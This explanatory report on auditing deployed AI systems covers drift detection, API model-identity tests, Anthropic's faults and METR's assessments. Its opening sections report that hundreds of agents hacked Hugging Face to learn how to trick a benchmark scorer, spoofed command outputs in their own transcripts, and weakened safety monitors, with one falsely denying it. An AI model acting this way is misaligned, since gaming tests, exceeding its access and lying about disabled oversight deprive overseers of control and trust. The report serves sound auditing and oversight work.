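Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. From these they concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated and about 700 had joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn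 how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

The difference affects how to fix the problem. If the agents were after solutions, hiding the solutions better might be enough. But the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and the benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. The agents had worked out how to generate the flags within hours, but they kept going because they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had never switched on that check.

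How OpenAI selected the records affected what the investigators could learn. It first gave them about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts chosen this way can show how an attack worked, but they don't reliably show how many agents stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out limitations in the data, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board.

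To check whether the larger set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if every message had matched, up to about 3 percent of all messages could still have come from agents outside the set. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators put their share of the recorded activity at a little over 90 percent.

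At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained fakes, in which the agents appeared to run one command while running another. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious test fakes, but could not rule out subtler ones. Relying on a record is risky when the system under examination can alter it. The copy of the message board has a similar weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the board.

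The investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts themselves, since many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for roughly 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators missed for some time. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent had acted maliciously by submitting harmful code under an innocent description. Wijk and colleagues say they might not have noticed if the model had lied to them.

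The finding that hundreds of agents took part is much more reliable than the finding about their motives, because investigators can trace messages to transcripts and count them. The account of the agents' reasons depends on what the agents wrote about themselves and on another model's reading of it. Rerunning the agents under different conditions, for example without impossible tasks, would help, but the investigators couldn't do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down after the incident.

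OpenAI also set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions. These did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the damage went or how good its own investigation was. The information about missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI's own account, which Wijk and colleagues did not check.

OpenAI has since increased its monitoring of its agents' reasoning and tool use, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also claims that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the attack. An auditor could test that claim by running those safeguards on the July transcripts. The auditor should also run them on a large set of ordinary transcripts, because if a safeguard raises a thousand false alarms a month, somebody may again dismiss a real alert.

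### Late notice and weakened monitors

A developer can detect an incident and still take a long time to tell the people affected. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

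A three-month delay could come from slow detection, slow review or a slow decision to tell anyone, and each needs a different fix. An auditor can tell them apart if the company records when the event happened, when the first alert came, when someone understood it and when the company notified the victim. India's new guidelines, which call for reports within six hours, would be hard to enforce without those times.

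Monitoring can also stop working without anyone noticing. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Asking an agent whether its monitor is running is therefore a poor way to check.

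Operators can check that a misuse monitor is working by sending a harmless test event through the system every hour and raising an alarm if the monitor fails to flag it. Auditors can ask for the record of these tests and check whether any agent has permission to change the monitor's settings. Without such a record, a month with few flags could mean either that there was little misuse or that the monitor was off.

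## Detecting unexpected changes after certification

An AI system can stop matching its audit report because an agent has weakened a safety monitor, but most other causes are more ordinary, such as a supplier replacing the model, an engineer editing a prompt, or a server starting to make arithmetic errors. An audit report can help people notice these changes if it is detailed enough for someone to repeat the auditor's measurements later and compare the results.

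### Using the report as a baseline

Suppose an auditor examines a law firm's contract-review agent in June. So that the report can serve as a baseline, the auditor records the model's version, hashes of the system prompt and filter rules, the tools and their permissions, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. The auditor also keeps a fixed set of test prompts, the agent's answers and the program that scored them. In September, someone checks the current configuration against the June record, reruns the prompts and compares the scores. If anything differs, they look for the cause.

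Comparing hashes reveals even a one-word edit to the prompt, which a test might miss. But a test can reveal a change that leaves the identifier the same, which matters most for rented models. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), suppliers typically offer versions that are supposed to stay fixed, but users have no practical way to verify this.

The agent's score may also move when the agent hasn't changed, if another AI model grades the answers and its supplier updates that model. The auditor can check for this by rescoring the saved June answers. After the first run, the vendor can also read the test prompts in its own logs and, deliberately or not, tune the agent to pass them, so a careful auditor holds back a second set of prompts.

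### Where a change can come from

| What changed | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | The supplier retrains the model to resist a new jailbreak | Test the bare model with the June settings |
| Configuration | An engineer loosens a filter | Compare hashes and settings, then restore the June settings in a test copy |
| Serving software and hardware | The supplier moves the model to different chips | Send the same prompts to the same model on another platform |
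| Outside data | The agent's search tool returns new web pages | Rerun the test with saved copies of the June pages |
| Users | Clients start uploading scanned handwriting | Compare samples of real requests from June and September |

The investigator should change one thing at a time. If the June score returns when the firm restores the June prompt, the prompt is probably the cause. With a rented model, the firm usually can't restore the old weights or servers, so it has to rule out everything it controls and then ask the supplier.

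A change in what users send an agent is easy to miss because it doesn't affect the agent's score on a fixed test. The agent may score 98 percent two months in a row while complaints double, because clients have started sending kinds of documents that the test set doesn't contain.

### Configuration drift

Configuration drift is change in prompts, filters, tools, routing or other settings that makes the deployed system differ from the audited one. It is often unintended. A developer may give the agent permission to delete files for one afternoon's work and forget to withdraw it, or someone may relax a filter that blocks too many harmless contracts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts for the chatbot Grok went live because of rogue employees or bad updates.

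Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, changed in three ways in spring 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes reasoned for so long at high effort that the program seemed frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its approach. On 16 April, the company added an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words.

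Users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April. The changes did not affect the API that other companies' programs use to reach the model, so an auditor who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong at any point in those seven weeks.

The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the harm only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

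### Telling a change from chance

Suppose the contract agent refused 98 percent of improper requests in June and 95 percent in September. Whether this is good evidence of a change depends on the number of prompts. The usual test divides the difference by the typical size of a difference due to chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, and p is the refusal rate for both tests combined (0.965). With 1,000 prompts in each test, z is about 3.7, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 3,000 comparisons. With 100 prompts in each, z is about 1.2, and chance would produce such a gap roughly a quarter of the time. An auditor using the smaller test could therefore report "no significant change" even though the failure rate had more than doubled.

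Frequent testing creates the opposite problem, false alarms. Testers commonly accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm per test, which means raising the alarm when z is above about 2 or below about −2. If the tests are independent, weekly testing of an agent that never changes has a 93 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93). The tests won't be fully independent if the tester compares every week with the same June sample, because if the agent did unusually well in June by chance, every later week will look worse. A large June sample reduces this problem.

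A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real changes. Accepting a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm each week lowers the yearly chance to about 5 percent, but a weekly test with 1,000 prompts would then catch the drop from 98 to 95 percent only about 64 percent of the time. It's often better to keep the looser threshold, rerun the test after any alarm, and act only if the second run agrees. If the two runs are independent, the chance of acting on a false alarm within a year is about 12 percent.

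### How an average can hide a rare failure

An agent's overall score can stay the same while its behavior changes in important ways. Suppose ten of the 1,000 prompts ask the agent for another client's documents. In June the agent refuses all ten, along with 970 of the other 990 improper requests. In September it refuses five of the ten and 975 of the others. The overall refusal rate is 98 percent both times, but in September the agent gives away confidential documents in response to half of the prompts that ask for them.

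A baseline report should therefore give results by category as well as overall. The categories where failure would do the most damage need far more than ten prompts, or the tester won't be able to tell a smaller decline from chance.

A real change in a score can also be misleading. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, an early attempt to track a commercial chatbot from outside. In the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and many readers concluded that the model had become much less capable.

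Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered that a number was prime and the June version nearly always answered that it wasn't, so neither was good at the task. The study also found that less of the June version's code would run as delivered, but largely because the model had started putting formatting marks around it. The critics agreed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed and that this could break customers' programs, but disputed that the study showed a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers to the test.

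The critics were right that the test should not have used only prime numbers, and evaluators can easily make the same mistake by writing a safety test that contains only prompts the agent should refuse.

### Checking which model an API serves

A firm that rents a model through an API can't inspect its weights. The supplier may save money by quantising the model (storing its weights with less precision) or by substituting a cheaper one.

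Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison between two piles of answers, one from the API and one from a trusted copy of the model. They count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If k(x, y) is that count, the distance between the piles is:

distance = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, and E means the average. The distance is large when answers within each set resemble each other more than they resemble answers in the other set. The tester can find out how large a distance chance would produce by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recalculating the distance each time.

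With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a quantised or watermarked model. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per audit, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the original model's. Some differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have. A supplier may have implemented a setting wrongly, so these differences don't prove dishonesty. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of four suppliers whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this link, and no supplier saw the results before publication.

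A dishonest supplier can probably beat this test. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that when only 20 percent of answers came from a quantised model, the test detected the substitution about as often as it would raise a false alarm. A supplier could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the real model.

Other simple checks did worse. Software trained to recognise each model's style could tell quantised models from originals only about 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family, and a line in the system prompt can make it give a false answer.

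Cai and colleagues found that log probabilities, the model's scores for the tokens it might produce, are the strongest evidence software-based methods can use to detect a changed model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that they can reveal a single step of further training. But many suppliers don't provide them, and those that do can stop. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, which lets outsiders verify what software and weights a chip is running. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3 percent. However, the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the supplier has to agree to use the hardware.

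There is evidence that model substitution happens in practice. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models that were used in 187 academic papers. They tested 24 model offerings from three resellers, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 percent of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but only about 37 percent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reseller that passes one check may not serve the same model later.

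A newer test, described in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), needs very little text. The tester asks a model to pick from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models have odd biases in such choices, and these differ even between models from the same company. The tester asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

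Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, with 1,000 audits of each. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5 percent of the time on average. This is good evidence that the test catches full substitution but weak evidence about false alarms, because only one of the 16 cases behind each average involves an honest supplier. The average could be 99.5 percent even if the test wrongly accused honest suppliers 8 percent of the time.

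The test can also reject the right model if its settings have changed. When Miao and colleagues asked DeepSeek's model to reply in a certain style or format, the test almost always rejected it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69 percent of the time after minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt. These rejections could wrongly suggest fraud to a customer checking the model's identity, but they are useful to someone looking for configuration drift.

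### Watching continuously

Running full benchmarks continuously is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues mention one project that monitored five APIs this way and stopped after 40 days because of the cost. Their own method uses prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely start of the model's reply. At temperature zero, a model normally begins its reply to a given prompt with the same token every time, but when two tokens are tied, it sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie.

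Chauvin and colleagues call these prompts border inputs. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change becomes arbitrarily strong relative to the noise if the top tokens are tied, and vanishes if one token is ahead. The tester finds border inputs by sending random short prompts three times each and keeping those that get different replies. This worked for 78 percent of the 131 commercial services they tried.

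Each later check takes 15 requests, three for each of five border inputs. If a model is still equally likely to return either of two tokens for an input, its three replies will all match by chance a quarter of the time. A single input would therefore be a poor test, but this would happen for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

On models with known alterations, the method had a 90 percent chance of ranking a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. A version of Gao and colleagues' test did nearly as well but would cost $67 a year. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 services, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one, a switch from one Mistral model to an entirely different one. The causes of the others are less certain, and the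 method can't show whether a change made a model more dangerous.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Suppliers can also degrade a model by accident without knowing it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September of that year.

The routing fault began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server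 as the first.

The effect also depended on where customers bought access. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. A firm that tested Claude through Google would have found almost no sign of the problem.

The text-corruption fault came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers with Google's TPU chips. Affected models occasionally produced tokens that should have been very unlikely, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English answer, or obvious errors in code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

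Anthropic had been working around the compiler fault since December 2024. Its models calculated the probability of each token with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code for the chips, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers. As a result, the steps sometimes gave different results for which token was most likely, and the model dropped the most likely token from consideration. In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code and removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause.

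This exposed a different bug that the workaround had been hiding, in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could behave differently when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and Sonnet 4.

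The company already ran benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks and tried changes on small groups first. The benchmarks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that had gone wrong but that users hadn't reported. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked random. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change.

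The routing fault was hard to detect. If a misrouted request was 20 percentage points more likely to fail, then with 0.8 percent of requests affected, the average score would have fallen by 0.16 points, far too little for a test of 1,000 prompts to detect. Even in the worst hour, it would have fallen by only 3.2 points. Because follow-up messages stayed on the same server, a tester who ran every prompt in one long session could easily have missed the fault.

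Anthropic fixed the routing on 4 September and had installed the fix on all platforms by 18 September. It replaced the approximate method with an exact one, added a test for unexpected characters, and said it would run quality tests continuously on its production systems. The continuous tests are probably the most valuable measure, because no test on a correctly configured server could have found the routing fault.

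They did not prevent the problems with Claude Code seven months later. At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced what customers described. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the same version as the public. In both episodes, users noticed the decline before the company could explain it. An auditor should therefore ask how a company records complaints and whether anyone compares their dates with the dates of the company's own changes.

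### Live certification

A certificate that lasts a year can't reflect faults that come and go within a month. Live certification flags or downgrades a certificate when the conditions it rests on stop holding. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption fails. They also propose matching the timing of audits to the speed of change.

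| What the auditor examines | When to examine it again |
|---|---|
| Governance and safety culture, which change slowly | At regular intervals, in depth |
| Major changes, such as new releases, and serious incidents | After each event |
| API behaviour and settings, which can change at any time | Continuously, with automated checks |

They also suggest that an oversight body run a public tracker listing each company's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. AIUC-1's quarterly retests partly meet this need.

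For the contract agent, the conditions might be that the model's version and the prompt's hash match the June report, that a person must approve outgoing email, and that the agent refuses at least 97 percent of improper requests in a weekly test. If someone switches off email approval, the certificate should lapse at once, because the finding about email depended on that approval. A new prompt hash might change the certificate's status to "changed since audit" until somebody reruns the tests. One bad weekly score should lead only to a repeat test, because false alarms are common.

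Such a scheme is only as reliable as the signals it receives. If the vendor's own software does the reporting, a fault in that software could keep a certificate valid when it should have been withdrawn. One defence is to make the certificate lapse unless a fresh, signed report arrives every day. An outsider should also run the tests, using the same access as ordinary customers. Buyers would have to look up the current status, because a copy of the certificate on the vendor's website could be out of date.

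### Malta's rule and the European Union's

*A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues, 2021) describes a certification scheme that Malta built around this problem several years before the EU AI Act. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority certifies AI systems, usually at the owner's request, although other regulators can make certification compulsory for particular uses. The owner writes a "blueprint" of what the system does, how it works and what its limits are, and an approved auditor checks the code against it. The owner needs another audit after every material change and must renew the certification every two years even if nothing has changed.

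The scheme also requires owners to monitor the system between audits. They must either use a "harness", which checks inputs and outputs against the limits in the blueprint, or justify not having one and explain how else they will contain the system. A separate "forensic node" records behaviour as it happens. A technical administrator must be able to halt the system and return it to an older version. The design is sensible, and the blueprint is very close to a baseline. But Ellul and McCarthy ran the authority when they wrote the paper, and the paper explains how the scheme should work without offering evidence that re-audits catch dangerous changes.

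The EU AI Act uses a narrower trigger, requiring a new assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For many uses, the provider can carry out the new assessment itself. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider specified in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

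The two rules could treat the same system differently. Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system retrains itself every month, within limits that the bank's supplier documented at the start. The EU rule would not require a new assessment for any of these updates, while Malta's would require an audit for any material update, even an expected one. The EU approach is more practical for systems that change constantly, but it relies heavily on the supplier correctly predicting at the start which changes will still be safe two years later.

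### What counts as a material change

A material change is one that puts an earlier audit conclusion in doubt, but nobody has found a good way to recognise one in advance. The size of the edit is a poor guide. Anthropic's two-sentence word limits for Claude Code measurably reduced the quality of its work. A routine load-balancing change, which few companies would think to report to an auditor, helped raise misrouting from 0.8 to 16 percent.

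A rule based on components, such as "any change to the weights or the prompt", is easy to apply, but it would require recertification far too often and would have missed the load balancing. If a vendor updated its agent every two weeks and each update required a new AIUC-1 certification, which usually takes four to eight weeks, the agent would never have a valid certificate.

A rule based on effects would require a new audit only when test results change. Suppose a vendor makes 50 changes a year, two of which seriously weaken the agent's safeguards, and an audit costs $40,000. Auditing every change would cost $2 million. If a quick test caught 90 percent of the harmful changes and flagged 5 percent of the harmless ones, the vendor would need about four audits a year, for roughly $170,000, and would miss a harmful change about once every five years. This is a good trade only if the 90 percent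 figure holds, and it may not, because a quick test can catch only the kinds of harm its prompts cover, and unexpected changes often cause harm that the test wasn't designed to find.

Requiring re-audits too often can also make systems less safe. If every change to a filter triggers a $40,000 re-audit, a vendor that discovers a security hole has a reason to delay the repair. It would be better to let vendors install urgent fixes immediately, with the certificate flagged until an auditor has checked them.

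A threshold also gives vendors a reason to split one large change into many small ones. Even an honest vendor could release six updates that each lower the refusal rate by half a percentage point, none of them large enough to trigger an audit, and end up with the drop from 98 to 95 percent. Whoever runs the tests should therefore compare each new version with the one the auditor examined, not with the version before it.

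## How access limits what an auditor can conclude

Anyone with an account can rerun an auditor's prompts and notice that a model refuses fewer improper requests than it used to. Finding out why, or whether the developer already knew, requires records and tools that only the developer can provide. Without them, an auditor can still write an accurate report, but its conclusions have to be narrower.

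### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor sends input to a system and reads the output, as a customer would. This is enough to show that a chatbot will explain how to break into a certain kind of server. If the chatbot refuses, the auditor can't tell from that alone whether the model lacks the knowledge, has it but was trained to refuse, or gave an answer that an outside filter blocked. The difference matters because a cleverly worded request may get past a refusal or a filter, but it can't extract knowledge the model lacks.

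Grey-box access gives the auditor access to part of the system's inner workings. The auditor might be able to switch off the filters, read the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers), or inspect samples of the developer's training and testing logs. Repeating the refused request with the filters off shows whether the model itself refuses it. The testing logs may show that the developer ran a safety test five times and published only the best result.

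White-box access includes the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. With this access, an auditor can train a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, then test what information it can provide. The auditor can also search the activations for signs that the model detects when it is being tested. Methods for interpreting activations are still unreliable, so even an auditor with complete access may not get a clear answer.

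Writers define these types of access differently. Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level combines black-box access with the model's chain of thought and a switch for its safety filters, which others would probably call grey-box access. A list of what the auditor could do is therefore more informative than the label.

### Access to the organisation

An auditor needs records of decisions, such as release checklists and logs of concerns that staff raised with their superiors, to tell whether a manager released a model despite a failed test. The model's weights don't show this. Incident records show whether the company fixed the cause of an earlier failure. Staff can describe in interviews how the company makes decisions in practice, although they may be reluctant to criticise their employer.

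Auditors can also look for gaps in the records of computing use. If the records account for only 80 percent of the chips' working hours, the gap could come from poor bookkeeping or an undisclosed model. Brundage and colleagues would treat either as a warning sign, since a company that can't account for its computing may not understand its own activities.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information auditors might see into four kinds: structural (policies and organisation charts), procedural (internal reports and designs of controls), operational (interviews, incidents and test output) and technical (code, logs and model evaluations). Companies can share policies and charts with little risk, but these show only what is supposed to happen. Technical information allows much better conclusions but does more damage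 if it leaks.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine both kinds of access in their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the forecasts of readiness date from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, plus some internal documents about one system | The auditor's own tests, brief attack testing, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already achievable |
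| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, computing records, safety documents, past incidents, staff from several departments | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive attack testing, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
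| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several separate teams, tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice | Physical checks of hardware, attempts to defeat the monitoring itself, rewards for whistleblowers | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

An AAL-1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It can't find abilities that take unusual skill to elicit, or anything the company deliberately hides. In the sample conclusion for this level, the auditor reports that in three weeks of testing through an API, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". This states the auditor's time and access without claiming that the system is incapable of such attacks.

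At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect sloppiness, cherry-picked test results and departures from policy in the areas they sample, but not problems elsewhere, secret training runs or sophisticated fraud. In the sample conclusion, the auditors repeated the company's tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". This finding doesn't cover earlier models, for which the company may have skipped the same check.

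An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, including large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. The sample conclusion for this level is that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold", which does not rule out smaller ones. The auditors also have to assume that nobody has compromised their monitoring equipment.

AAL-4 does not rely on that assumption. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat. An auditor at this level could confirm compliance with limits on training "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". New methods of evasion and unknown flaws in the cryptography could still defeat the audit.

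An audit's level describes the strength of its evidence, not the quality of the company. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are terrible, so a company that advertises "AAL-3" without the audit's conclusion tells buyers very little about its safeguards.

### Whether the forecasts came true

AAL-1 audits already existed at the time of the forecast. Brundage and colleagues count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first. METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged that its practices would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

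METR's access grew only a little in early 2026, and its March review was still mainly a check of Anthropic's own argument. For that review, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of another sabotage report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

The forecast for AAL-2 looks somewhat optimistic. METR came closest to that level in an eleven-week review at Anthropic, which began in August 2026, after the forecast period. The review included interviews and records of training compute, but it examined how fast the company's research was accelerating, not whether its safeguards worked. The forecasts for the two highest levels aren't due until 2027, and both depend on large investments. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could bring it closer to the continuous access of AAL-3.

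### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI systems greatly speed up the development of better AI systems, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Outsiders can't measure this speedup well because most of the relevant research happens inside a few companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came from an unusually deep attempt to measure it.

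METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, or about half a year of one person's work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models.

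METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

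The team also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting human researchers. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The assessment shows why several kinds of access are useful. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Individual productivity differs from the company's overall progress, but an auditor with only the interviews and staff polls might have overestimated the acceleration several-fold.

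METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, according to its summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. But the team's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it wasn't confident in its final view. If it had stopped after five weeks, it might have published a different answer in good faith.

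Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so the assessment provides no evidence on that question.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It told METR it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

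METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This protection takes little effort and makes a large difference, because readers can discount a conclusion accordingly only if they know that most of the best evidence is missing.

The benchmark result is the easiest part to check, and people have challenged it. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually produces a one-off jump in ability. If the analysis allows for that jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, though for a different reason. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities,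 or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one that Anthropic had left unredacted. This is probably true, since METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the higher figure more seriously. But neither Ord nor other readers can check it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

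A reader can therefore be fairly confident that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has sped up, but less confident that it has doubled. The 80 percent figure is based almost entirely on METR's judgement, which METR calls substantially uncertain.

One reason to give that judgement weight is that METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it did accept free use of the company's models. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions.

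### Comparing the public and private risk reports

METR's access also let it compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's warning threshold is two years of progress in one year, and it plans to have much stronger security and monitoring in place at that point.

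*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

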